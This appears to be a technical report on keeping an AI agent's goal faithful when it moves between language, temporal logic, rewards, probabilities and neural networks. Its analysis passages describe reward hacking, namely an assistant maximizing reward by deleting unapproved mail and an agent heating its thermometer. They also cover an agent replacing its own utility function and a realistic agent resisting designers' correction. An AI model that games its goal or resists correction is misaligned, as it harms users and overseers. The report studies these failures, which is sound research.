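# Keeping a goal intact when an agent translates it between language, logic, probability and neural networks

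## What a goal looks like in each format, and what it means to preserve it

Goal translation is the conversion of an agent's goal from one representation, or format, into another. People usually state goals in ordinary language. Engineers then turn them into logical formulas that a program can check, numerical scores for a learning algorithm to increase, or training data that shapes the weights of a neural network. An agent built on a language model also restates its instructions whenever it writes a plan or hands work to another agent. Each step produces a new statement of the goal, which can be well formed and still specify something the person did not want. A translation is *faithful* if it keeps the intended meaning. Work on faithful translation comes from formal verification, reinforcement learning, neurosymbolic systems (which join neural networks to logical rules) and agent foundations,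 the mathematical theory of agents and their goals.

These fields share little vocabulary, so we will use one small goal as an example in every notation. A user tells an email assistant, "Clear out old newsletters, but delete nothing I have not approved."

### One goal in five formats

The assistant is an *agent*, a word de Blanc (2011) uses in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* for any person or thing that acts in pursuit of a goal. A *state* is the situation at one moment, that is, which messages the mailbox holds, how old they are, and which ones the user has approved. The *actions* are asking the user about a message, deleting a message, and stopping. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as "if an old newsletter has approval, delete it; otherwise ask about the next one".

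As a **sentence**, the goal combines a task with a side constraint on how the assistant may do it. The wording doesn't specify how old a newsletter must be to count as old, and "approved" could mean approving each message separately or all of them at once. The constraint clearly covers every message in the mailbox, not only the newsletters, though a hasty reader may miss this. Suppose the user means newsletters at least 90 days old and wants to approve each message separately before the assistant deletes it.

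**Linear temporal logic** (LTL) can state this reading exactly. LTL describes sequences of events with the operators G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next step"), U ("until") and W ("weak until"). Let ask(m) be a step at which the assistant asks about message m, and yes(m) such a step with a yes for an answer. The goal is then a pair of formulas:

For every old newsletter m: F ask(m) ∧ G(yes(m) → F delete(m))

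For every message m: ¬delete(m) W yes(m)

In words, the assistant asks about every old newsletter and deletes each one that gets a yes, and it never deletes a message before getting a yes for that message. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) evaluates formulas of this kind over the recorded tool calls of language-model agents, writing out "for every m" as one copy of the formula per item. In this framework, a program can block an action that would breach the constraint, because nothing later could repair the breach. The task half can be judged a failure only when the run ends, because until then the assistant can still ask about the remaining newsletters. The formulas can also distinguish an assistant that asks before deleting from one that deletes before asking, whereas a goal that mentions only the final mailbox cannot, since both may leave identical mailboxes.

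A **reward function** assigns a number to each step, and training searches for the policy with the largest total. Suppose an assistant earns 1 for each old newsletter it deletes and loses 10 for each message it deletes without approval. Most training also discounts later rewards, say by a factor of 0.9 per step. A folder holds 30 old newsletters, and the user has approved deleting 28 and refused the other 2. The mail program has a button that empties the folder in one step. Deleting the 28 one at a time earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ..., or about 9.5. Pressing the button earns 30 − 20 = 10, so the best policy violates the user's refusals. Raising the penalty to 11 would fix this for this folder. But single deletions can never total more than 10 at this discount, so for any fixed penalty, there is a folder large enough that pressing the button earns more.

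*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) makes the same point about robots, where a penalty for collisions only trades collisions off against progress. Another limitation is that the usual reward function depends on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on the history. If the mail program's state does not store approvals, no such function can distinguish a permitted deletion from a forbidden one.

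A *utility function* scores whole outcomes instead of steps. An outcome's score could be the number of old newsletters cleared, or −1,000 if the assistant has deleted an unapproved message. This solves the problem with the button, but the assistant could still prefer a gamble. A shortcut that clears 29 newsletters with a 1-in-2,000 risk of a wrong deletion has an expected utility of about 28.5, which is higher than the safe policy's 28. De Blanc prefers utility to reward because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the builder cares about. However, utilities are assigned to states of the agent's world model, its inventory of what exists, and can lose their meaning if the agent replaces that model.

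A **probability requirement** limits the risk itself. In the notation Gross uses, P≤0.01(F wrong) means that the chance of a wrong deletion ever happening is at most one in a hundred. The user never gave the number 0.01. Read strictly, "nothing" means a probability of zero, whereas 0.01 would allow about a hundred runs with a wrong deletion in ten thousand mailboxes. But an assistant that occasionally misreads a "no" may be unable to meet a bound of zero. The choice of operator also matters. P≥0.99(¬wrong U cleared) combines the task and the constraint in one line, but "until" covers only the time before the mailbox is clear, so the assistant may delete anything afterwards.

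Last, the goal can exist only as **behaviour in a neural network**. A policy network takes the state as a list of numbers and computes one output per action, and the agent takes the action with the largest output. Gross shows how such a network can implement a rule exactly, using relu(z), the larger of z and 0. The value old = relu(age − 89) − relu(age − 90) is 1 for a message at least 90 days old and 0 for a younger one. If "newsletter" and "approved" are also 0 or 1, relu(old + newsletter + approved − 2) is 1 only when all three hold, and a large weight from that unit to "delete" completes the rule in five neurons. Ordinary training instead adjusts the weights step by step until the behaviour scores well, and it may not produce a neuron that represents approval. If the user happened to approve every old newsletter in the training logs, a network that ignores approval fits those logs perfectly.

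### Three standards of preservation

Whether these formats hold the same goal depends on what has to stay the same. The standard can be *truth* (the same outcomes count as success), *preference* (outcomes keep the same ranking) or *behaviour* (the same policies come out best). *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) makes similar distinctions. In its setup, a designer must express a task as a reward for a learner. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and the reward succeeds only if it reproduces whichever the designer meant.

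A translation can preserve what counts as success but lose which failures are worse. In a grid world that Abel and colleagues use, with a goal square and a fire square, "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" picks out the best behaviour but does not rank an agent that harmlessly stays at the start above one that walks into the fire. The newsletter formulas have the same gap, since they are false both of a run that leaves one approved newsletter behind and of a run that wipes the mailbox. This does no harm while success is possible, but once the mail server refuses to delete one approved message, every run fails and the formulas give no reason to prefer the mild failure. A ranking has the reverse defect. It places 28 cleared newsletters above 27 without settling whether 27 is good enough, so anyone who turns a score back into a formula must supply a cut-off.

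Preference can survive without behaviour as soon as chance enters. These two scorings rank the outcomes identically:

| Outcome | Scoring A | Scoring B |
|---|---|---|
| All approved newsletters cleared | 10 | 10 |
| Nothing cleared | 9 | 1 |
| A wrong message deleted | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the assistant can either stop now, which clears nothing, or go ahead, which ends well with probability 0.8 and in a wrong deletion with probability 0.2. Going ahead is worth 8 on both scorings. Stopping is worth 9 on scoring A and 1 on scoring B, so the best policy is to stop under A and go ahead under B. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) states the general result that the order of outcomes alone is not enough to find the best policy in an environment with chance. To keep preferences over gambles, a translation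 may only multiply all the utilities by the same positive number and add a constant.

A translation can also preserve behaviour without preserving preferences. Swapping the values of the bottom two rows in scoring A makes a wrong deletion score higher than an idle assistant. While the assistant can clear everything safely, doing so is the best policy under both versions, so no test of the best policy reveals the difference. The difference appears when the user goes offline and the assistant must either stop or guess. The behaviour standard therefore always implicitly means "the same behaviour in this environment".

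Near-agreement in behaviour is also weak evidence that a network meets a requirement. In an experiment by Gross, language models wrote the weights of small policy networks and then repaired them against a list of optimal actions. One repair made the network match the list in 98.4% of states but broke the safety requirement. The network met the requirement again after a round of feedback from a verification tool.

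Some goals cannot meet the behaviour standard in a given format. According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), no reward function of the usual kind captures "always go in the same direction", because if always-left and always-right are both best policies, any mixture of the two is also best, including one that switches direction.

### Sound and complete translations

Under the truth standard, a translation can err by permitting behaviour the user did not intend or by excluding behaviour the user did intend. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the user's request η and the formula ψ as sets of permitted behaviours, written ⟦η⟧ and ⟦ψ⟧. A correct formalization is both sound and complete. The formula is *sound* if ⟦ψ⟧ ⊆ ⟦η⟧, so that it permits only behaviour the user intended, and *complete* if ⟦η⟧ ⊆ ⟦ψ⟧,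 so that it permits all the behaviour the user intended.

The newsletter constraint becomes sound but incomplete if W is replaced with U, giving ¬delete(m) U yes(m) for every message m. Weak until (W) allows runs in which the yes never comes, provided the deletion never comes either, while plain until (U) requires the yes. The new formula still admits only runs that the user would accept, but it rejects every run in which even one message in the mailbox, tax records included, is never approved for deletion, and that rules out almost every real run.

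The formula F delete(m) → F yes(m) is a complete but unsound version of the constraint. It means that if the assistant ever deletes a message, the user approves the deletion at some time. It is complete because every intended run satisfies it, and unsound because it also allows a run in which the assistant deletes the message first and gets the yes an hour later.

Some papers swap the meanings of "soundness" and "completeness". Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls a specification sound if it does not reject valid behaviour and complete if it does reject wrong behaviour. *SpecRL* (2026) measures a specification against a program instead of a user's intent, and likewise calls it sound if it allows everything the program does. A high "soundness" score in either work therefore corresponds to completeness as Dai and colleagues define it. This report uses both words as Dai and colleagues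 do from here on.

Errors can also be sorted by what happened to the content. *FormalRx* (2026), a taxonomy of errors in formalized mathematics, distinguishes missing, redundant and incorrect premises, and has another category for concepts the translator misunderstood. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists omission, fabrication and contradiction. For goals, the useful categories are loss, addition and reinterpretation. A summary that keeps only "clear out old newsletters" has lost the side constraint, which often happens when an agent compacts a long conversation. The 90 days and the 0.01 are additions. Some addition is unavoidable because a formula cannot leave "old" vague. Changing "approved" to "the user raised no objection within a day" is a reinterpretation, because every word of the original still has a counterpart but one of them now means something else.

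Loss can make a formula too strict, and addition can make it too permissive. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* gives the case of a dropped antecedent, where "everything with property P has property Q" becomes "everything has property Q". Similarly, if a translation drops "old" from the newsletter task, the assistant must also ask about last week's issue.

### The missing original

All these verdicts relied on a stipulated reading: 90 days, one yes per message, the yes before the deletion. A real user doesn't supply one. Lahiri gives the example of two users who make the same request, to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one expects 1, 2, 3, 4, and the other expects 1, 3, 4 because they want every repeated number removed entirely. The intent that would decide between these readings exists only in the user's head, and Lahiri concludes that only the user can be the final authority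 on whether a specification is right. In Dai and colleagues' definitions, ⟦η⟧ is a well-defined mathematical set, but only the user knows what is in it, so no program can test whether ⟦ψ⟧ equals it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting verification problem as circular, because checking that a formal statement has the right meaning requires a correct formal statement to compare it with.

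Once a goal exists in one precise format, software can often check the next translation. A solver can often prove two formulas equivalent, a model checker can compute the probability that a policy meets a requirement, and Abel and colleagues give efficient algorithms that find a reward function for a given task or establish that none exists. But these methods all treat the first written version as correct, so they don't catch errors made in writing it down. The user also may not have had a complete intention to begin with. Someone who says "old newsletters" may never have considered how old a newsletter must be to count until the assistant asks about one from eleven weeks ago.

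## Mathematical conditions under which a translation preserves truth or value

Whether a translation between two precise formats preserves a goal is a mathematical question. It is easiest to answer when there is already a fixed map between the two representations, such as a table that pairs each old term or state with a new one.

### Renaming the terms of a sentence

For goals stated in logic, the standard condition comes from the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and Rod Burstall. By the late 1970s, computer science was using many different logics, and they wanted results that would hold in all of them. Their paper *Institutions* (1992) defines a logical system, or *institution*, by its vocabularies, the sentences each vocabulary can form, the worlds each vocabulary can describe, and a relation that fixes which worlds satisfy which sentences.

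A translation starts from a map φ from an old vocabulary to a new one. Sentences move forwards along φ, as each old symbol gives way to its new counterpart. Worlds move backwards. To redescribe a new world in old terms, one looks up the counterpart of each old symbol and copies its truth value. Diaconescu (2019), in *Introducing H, an institution-based formal specification and verification language*, describes this backward step as forgetting how the new world interprets some of its symbols. The *satisfaction condition* requires the two movements to agree. For every old sentence ρ and every new world M′,

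M′ satisfies φ(ρ) if and only if M′, redescribed in the old vocabulary, satisfies ρ.

Suppose the email assistant moves to a mail program with different labels. The old program marked messages as *deleted* and *approved*, while the new one uses *trashed*, *consented* and *starred*. The map sends *deleted* to *trashed* and *approved* to *consented*. Leaving time aside, the side constraint "deleted → approved" becomes "trashed → consented". If a message is trashed and starred but lacks the user's consent, the new sentence is false. In the old vocabulary, which has no label for the star, the same message is deleted and not approved, so the old sentence is false too. The two sentences have the same truth value in all eight possible worlds, because "→" connects the same pair of truth values in both.

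A map may also send two old symbols to the same new one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Institution Theory* gives an example where π₁ and π₂ both become π, so "¬π₁ ∧ π₂" becomes the contradiction "¬π ∧ π". Similarly, the instruction "archive it but don't delete it" would become a contradiction in a mail program that used one label, *removed*, for both archived and deleted messages. The satisfaction condition would still hold, because every message in the new program, redescribed in old terms, is either both archived and deleted or neither, and the old instruction is false in both cases. The condition therefore guarantees that the two sentences agree about every world the new vocabulary can describe, but not that the goal is still achievable.

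In the previous section's terms, such a translation is always sound, because it permits only worlds that the original permits. It is also complete if every old world has a counterpart among the new ones. Goguen and Burstall prove that, in that case, redescribing the worlds that satisfy the translated sentences gives exactly the worlds that satisfied the originals.

Some critics have argued for requiring only half of the condition, that whenever a new world satisfies the translated sentence, its redescription satisfies the original. For an agent's goal, this half is soundness, and it may be all a user wants from a side constraint. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the reply that almost all the general theorems need both halves, and that the known exceptions come from badly chosen definitions of the map.

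The condition takes the map for granted. If φ sent *approved* to *opened*, the constraint would become "trashed → opened", and the assistant could delete any message the user had read. The satisfaction condition would hold exactly as before, because the redescription would count every opened message as approved. Kent (2018), in *The Institutional Approach*, which applies institutions to ontologies, divides the work accordingly. People first decide which terms of two ontologies correspond, a step Kent regards as creative, and software then works out the consequences automatically. (De Blanc's attempt to compute a map when nobody supplies one belongs to the next section.)

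The condition also assumes that goals are yes-or-no. Goguen and Burstall mention a proposal to let satisfaction take other values, such as the answer to a database query. The natural counterpart for utilities is that the utility of a new state equals the old utility of its redescription.

### Merging states with different utilities

That equation always has a solution if each new state has exactly one description in old terms. The new utility function then assigns the same utility to states the old model didn't distinguish. If the new mail program separates messages in the trash from messages erased for good, both get the utility of "deleted", even though the user may care a great deal about the difference.

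Compression is harder, because a map f sends several old states to one new state. A new utility function V preserves the old function U if V(f(s)) = U(s) for every old state s. Such a V exists exactly when all states merged together have equal utility under U, because V assigns only one number to each new state. If the utilities are equal, V can use that shared number. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Luo and Baltieri, 2026) uses a general form of this test, applied to rewards and transitions as well as utilities.

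If a merged group fails the test, any single value assigned to it will be wrong for at least one of the cases it contains. Suppose deleting a message with approval has utility 10, deleting it without approval has utility −6, and keeping it has utility 0. A new model records only whether the message is "gone" or "kept". If the designer assigns the value v to "gone", the worst error is the larger of |10 − v| and |−6 − v|. This is smallest at the midpoint, v = 2, where it equals 8, half the spread of 16 between the two utilities. With several groups, assigning each group its midpoint gives a worst error of half the largest spread within any group.

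Choosing by the substitute score can lose twice as much value as the score's largest error. The assistant scores "gone" at 2 and "kept" at 0, so it prefers to delete. If the user would say yes when asked, asking first would yield 10 and deleting at once yields −6, but both end in "gone", so the assistant scores them equally. If it skips the question, it loses 16, the full difference between the two values. The loss cannot exceed 16, because the substitute overrates the chosen option by at most 8 and underrates the rejected one by at most 8.

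A designer might use an average instead of the midpoint. If 95% of past deletions had approval, the average utility of "gone" is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 6 = 9.2. This gives correct expected utilities as long as the 95% holds. But the assistant's behaviour determines that figure, and the new scoring gives it no reason to keep asking for approval. Averages are safe only when chance alone decides which of the merged states occurs, with no influence from the agent.

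### Decisions over many steps

When an agent acts repeatedly, states with the same immediate reward can still lead to different futures. For example, two mailboxes might differ only in whether a backup is running. Deleting a message earns the same reward in both, but if the user wants the message back a week later, only one mailbox can restore it. Merging the two states would hide this difference, which affects the long-term value of deleting the message.

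Reinforcement learning usually describes such problems as a *Markov decision process*, which specifies the states, the actions, the probability of each next state, the reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ below 1. A grouping of its states is a *bisimulation* if any two states s₁ and s₂ in the same group meet two requirements for every action a:

- the rewards are equal, r(s₁, a) = r(s₂, a);
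- for every group G, the total probability of moving into G is the same from s₁ as from s₂.

An algorithm can find the coarsest such grouping by first grouping states with equal rewards, then repeatedly splitting any group whose members differ in their probabilities of reaching other groups, until no group splits. The mailboxes with and without a backup would separate in an early round, as would any earlier states that lead to them with different probabilities. An optimal policy for the merged process is also optimal for the original one.

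Equality of total value is a weaker requirement. With γ = 0.95, a state that gives a reward of 0.95 now and nothing later has the same value as one that gives nothing now and 1 at the next step. Zhang and colleagues point out that such differences can cancel in the total, so states of equal value need not behave alike. Grouping by value could therefore merge a run that never breaks a side constraint with one that breaks it but earns enough reward later to compensate.

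Zhang and colleagues treat safety properties, value functions and measures of similarity between states as instances of one construction, and prove that each remains valid when a bisimulation carries it from the original system to the merged one. Their rule for safety properties marks a merged state as safe if at least one of its members is safe. This works in an exact bisimulation because all members of a merged state face the same risks, so if one is safe, they all are. If the grouping is only approximate, the same rule could certify a merged state that contains an unsafe member. The theorems cover only exact maps, and the paper leaves approximate ones to future work.

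Exact bisimulations are rare in practice, since hardly any two situations are identical. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, calculate how much an agent can lose by merging states that are merely similar. They scale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected discounted total from taking that action and then acting optimally. If merged states have Q-values within ε of each other for every action, then the best policy of the merged process, applied to the original process, loses at most

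2ε / (1 − γ)².

Abel and colleagues use γ = 0.95 in their experiments, which makes the bound 800ε and the largest possible total 1/(1 − γ) = 20. An ε of 0.001 limits the loss to 0.8, or 4% of that maximum, and an ε of 0.01 limits it to 8, or 40%. When ε is 0.025 or more, the bound is at least as large as the maximum, so it guarantees nothing.

The first factor of 1/(1 − γ) in the bound comes from errors in the Q-values. Merging replaces each Q-value with one based on averages over the group, which introduces an error of up to ε at each step. Later errors feed back into earlier values, so the error in a value is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + ... = ε/(1 − γ). An agent that chooses by these values can lose twice that amount in a single choice, as the email assistant lost twice the error of its substitute utility. The agent can lose this much at every step, and the discounted sum of these losses gives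 the second factor of 1/(1 − γ). This factor is roughly the agent's horizon, the number of steps that matter to it, so the bound grows with the square of the horizon. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 20,000ε, while the maximum total reward is 100.

Computing Q-values means solving the original problem first, which defeats much of the purpose of merging. A designer can instead compare rewards and transition probabilities directly. If these are within ε, Abel and colleagues show that the loss is at most

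(2ε + 2γε(|S| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³,

where |S| is the number of original states. With 100 states and γ = 0.95, this exceeds the maximum total once ε reaches about 0.000013.

Both bounds describe the worst case, and actual losses can be far smaller. In one experiment, a taxi had to collect passengers and take them to their destinations. With ε between 0.02 and 0.025, merging reduced the number of states without lowering value, although at 0.02 the Q-value bound allowed a loss of 16 out of 20. Above 0.025, performance fell sharply. Abel and colleagues attribute the drop to the task, in which a taxi that lacks one crucial piece of information completes no trips and earns nothing. In a randomly generated process with many near-optimal policies, value declined smoothly.

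A small bound on lost reward can also be too loose to enforce a side constraint. Suppose the assistant handles one message at a time, earning 1 for each approved deletion and losing 10 for each unapproved one. Adding 10 to these rewards and dividing by 11 rescales them to run from 0 to 1, so a bound of 0.8 on the loss in the new scale is 8.8 in the old one. After discounting, a single unapproved deletion at the sixth step or later reduces the total reward by less than 8.8. An agent within 4% of the maximum could therefore still delete a message the user wanted to keep.

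*Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) loosens the requirements for merging states. It represents each merged state as a fixed mixture of original states, say 70% one state and 30% another, and averages rewards in those proportions. The averages preserve the ranking of policies if every action's distribution over next states is a weighted combination of the fixed mixtures. This is the safe case for averages described above, because the agent's choices can change how often each mixture occurs but not the proportions inside it. In one of the paper's examples, every action leads to one of two distributions or to an even blend of them, so two merged states are enough. By the paper's count, the standard definition needs at least three. Merging reduces the computation needed to evaluate policies, but the agent's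 policy still depends on the original states.

Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, replaces the yes-or-no test of bisimulation with a distance. The distance between two state-action pairs is the difference in their rewards plus γ times the distance between their distributions over next states. The method can also match different actions in different states. When a walking robot's left foot is planted, "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg, and one step later it means moving the left. Rosas proves that the error in an agent's estimate of the optimal values is at most

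(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ),

where the learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the merged problem and the abstraction error comes from the distances between merged pairs. With γ = 0.95 and an abstraction error of 0.01, the guarantee cannot fall below 0.2 however long the agent trains. Rosas therefore suggests starting with a coarse model and refining it once the learning error has shrunk to the size of the abstraction error.

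All these measures of similarity depend on the reward function in use when the designer merges the states. If the designer builds a compact model for the task "clear out old newsletters" and adds the rule about approval later, they may have merged approved and unapproved messages into one state, in which case no reward defined on the model can separate them.

### Changes that are harmless

Rescaling utilities, as described in the previous section, is one change that leaves every decision the same. The expected value of aU + b is a times the expected value of U, plus b, so when a > 0 the ranking of options doesn't change. The multiplier must apply to the whole goal, because doubling the reward for cleared newsletters without also doubling the penalty for unapproved deletions produces a different goal.

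Adding a constant to the reward at every step is safe only if the agent cannot change how long the run lasts. Suppose finishing the job earns 10 and ends the run, while idling earns nothing. If a designer adds 1 to every step, finishing at once earns 11, but with γ = 0.95 idling forever earns 20, so the best policy becomes never to finish.

Designers often want to add rewards for intermediate progress, because an agent that receives a reward only at the end learns slowly. A bonus of 1 for each question to the user might seem a sensible way to teach the email assistant to ask before deleting. But an assistant with such a bonus can profit from asking about the same message over and over. Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of bonus that avoids this problem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number for each state, and adds

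γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′. Over a run, the positive part of each bonus cancels against the negative part of the next, since the discounted sum is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + ... = −Φ(s₀).

The total bonus depends only on the starting state, so every policy's score shifts by the same amount and the best policies stay the best. If a run ends, its final state must have zero potential for the cancellation to be complete. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of bonus based on states and actions changes the best policy for some environment and original reward.

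If Φ is the number of different messages the assistant has asked about and γ = 0.95, the first question earns a bonus of 0.95. Repeating that question leaves Φ at 1, so the bonus is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05.

A harmless change of reward can still affect which states a later compression merges. Potential-based shaping lowers all the Q-values in a state s by Φ(s). Two states with identical Q-values but potentials of 0 and 1 will differ by 1 after shaping, and a program that merges states with similar Q-values will keep them apart. Shaping can also make two states' Q-values equal, if they differed by the same amount for every action and the potentials cancel that difference. Merging the states is legitimate in that case, because the agent should choose the same action in both.

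## Rebuilding a utility function when the world model changes

An agent that learns from experience may replace its world model without having a mapping from old states to new ones. De Blanc describes an agent trained in classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the agent's utility function does too. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, the model may contain nothing for the utility function to evaluate. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. The agent cannot plan towards its goal until it has a version of the goal in terms of the new model.

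### Matching two models by their behaviour

De Blanc's method computes the missing map between the two models from how they behave. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces an observation. The possible actions and observations are the same in both models, so the method can use them to compare the two.

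The map φ assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. A new state's utility is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities. A second map, φ⁻¹, runs from old states to new ones, although it need not be an exact inverse. A program tests a pair of maps in four steps:

1. Take a new state and use φ to describe it in old terms.
2. Use the old model to predict the result of an action.
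3. Translate the prediction back into new terms with φ⁻¹.
4. Compare it with the new model's own prediction for that action.

The program repeats the test in the other direction and checks that matched states produce similar observations. It measures each discrepancy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another, and adjusts both maps to minimize the total. The aim is an approximate bisimulation between the two models.

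De Blanc tries this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The program found several locally optimal maps, and the best of ten runs gave this one:

| New cell | Matching old cell |
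|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

Only new cell 5 corresponds to the old right end, so it gets a utility of 1 and the other cells get 0.

The observations determine how φ matches the two ends of the corridor. If φ matched new cell 5 with old cell 3, the old model would predict with certainty that the agent sees neither end, while the new model predicts that it sees the right end. The divergence between those predictions is infinite, so the program rejects the match. The match is less exact in the middle of the corridor. When the agent steps right from new cell 3, the new model puts it in cell 4. In the old model, the same step starts in cell 2 or 3 and ends in cell 3 or 4. Translating that result back gives only a 36% chance of new cell 4 and a 50% chance of the right end. De Blanc observes that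 mapping a state to the other model and back nearly recovers the original, but new cell 3 maps back to itself only 28% of the time.

In the four-cell corridor, a programmer who wanted the agent to stand at the right end would write the same utility function as one who wanted it to stand three steps from the left wall, next to a power socket. In the five-cell corridor, the first goal puts the agent in cell 5 and the second puts it in cell 4. No method that works only from the old utility function and the two models can tell which goal the programmer had, since both goals give it identical inputs. Cell 5 seems the obvious answer because "stand at the end" is a natural goal, and De Blanc mentions cell 4 as a less plausible solution.

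The method also has no basis for distinguishing two states that behave alike but differ in value. Suppose the email assistant's old model has one state for a message that is gone for good and another for a message that survives on a backup server. Also suppose that deletion leads to either state with equal probability, and the assistant can never check which occurred. Swapping the two states changes no predictions, so a map that confuses them scores as well as one that keeps them apart, even if the user cares a great deal about the backup.

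Translating graded utilities can also change an agent's attitude to risk. If the old cells have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, the map above gives the five new cells utilities of 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. The old agent was indifferent between standing in cell 2 and a fair gamble between its two neighbours, because both were worth 1. The new agent values cell 2 at 1 and the same gamble at 0.75, so it prefers cell 2. Even spacing (0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25, 3) would avoid this, but preferring it requires a further assumption about what the programmer wanted. Designers could build in a general preference for smooth, symmetrical or simple utility functions, but they would then have to decide how much weight to give each property.

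The agent may also not need to compute the map from scratch, because the evidence that leads it to a new model usually indicates how the old terms relate to the new ones. Special relativity, for example, came with rules for combining velocities that approximate the old rules at low speeds. Similarly, an agent that finds a fifth cell by walking the corridor learns where that cell is, but de Blanc's criterion does not use this information.

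De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It doesn't cover models with continuous states or agents that get new sensors. It might work best before deployment, when programmers could write the utility function for one model they understand and translate it automatically into every other model the agent might adopt.

### Goals about observations, and agents that keep their goals

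A designer can avoid the crisis by defining the goal over the agent's observations, or *percepts*. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, works this way: it maximizes the values that arrive in its reward channel. An agent whose goal is a thermometer reading of 20 degrees can keep that goal however much its model of physics changes, because the possible readings stay the same. However, it can achieve the goal by holding a match to the thermometer while the room freezes.

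An agent might also deliberately change its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can rewrite their own utility function at any step. In its example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and earns rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent uses this command depends on how it evaluates the future.

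Suppose the discount factor is 0.95, so the largest possible total is 20. The agent expects a total of 12 if it keeps playing seriously, while a successor that is satisfied with anything would play badly and earn only 2 by the original standard.

| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Keep the goal | Replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | 12 | 20 |
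| Ignorant | By its current utility function, assuming its current policy will continue | 12 | 12 |
| Realistic | By its current utility function, using the policy it will actually follow | 12 | 2 |

Everitt and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. Always switching to the constant utility function is optimal for a hedonistic agent. An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions by the original utility function in every situation it actually reaches. The proof works forward one step at a time. The agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, so a successor that would act worse after any one of them has a lower expected value now, and an optimal agent doesn't choose it.

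The theorem assumes that the agent knows how its actions will modify it, and that neither its beliefs nor its utilities depend directly on the modifications. It also does not rule out other kinds of tampering. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent might still alter the chess program so that it gives rewards without a win.

The theorem does not settle how to translate a goal, because its utility functions apply to histories of actions and observations, which a new world model leaves unchanged. If utilities apply to states of the four-cell corridor instead, a realistic agent that discovers a fifth cell can't make the comparison the theorem requires. It would have to compare a successor that seeks the right end with one that seeks cell 4 by evaluating their futures with its current utility function, which has no values for the new model's five cells. Using either successor's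 utility function instead would simply favor that successor.

Once the agent settles on one version, the theorem applies to that version. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent resists its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function. It would also resist attempts to correct a mistranslated goal.

### Variables that any adequate model must contain

Some quantities carry over however the new model works. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, identify conditions that guarantee this. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different *latent variables*, quantities that nobody observes directly. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's latent variable determines hers, whatever model Bob uses. A latent variable Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

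- **Mediation:** given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

For example, a machine might pick red or blue at random, print that colour on two cards, and add an independent random digit to each. The colour is a natural latent because anyone can read it off either card (redundancy) and, once they know it, one card gives no further information about the other (mediation). "The colour and the first card's digit" also satisfies mediation but fails redundancy, because the second card doesn't show the first card's digit. If Bob's model contained only the colour, he couldn't translate this variable.

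Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that both agents' latents satisfy mediation. Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

To see why naturalness is enough, let f₁ be the rule for reading Alice's latent from X₁ and f₂ the rule for reading it from X₂. Given any value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But the two readings always agree, and independent quantities can do that only if each has a single possible value. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's. To see why naturalness is necessary, suppose Bob uses X₁ as his latent. This satisfies mediation, since X₁ has no uncertainty left once Bob knows it. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too, and these two requirements together are redundancy.

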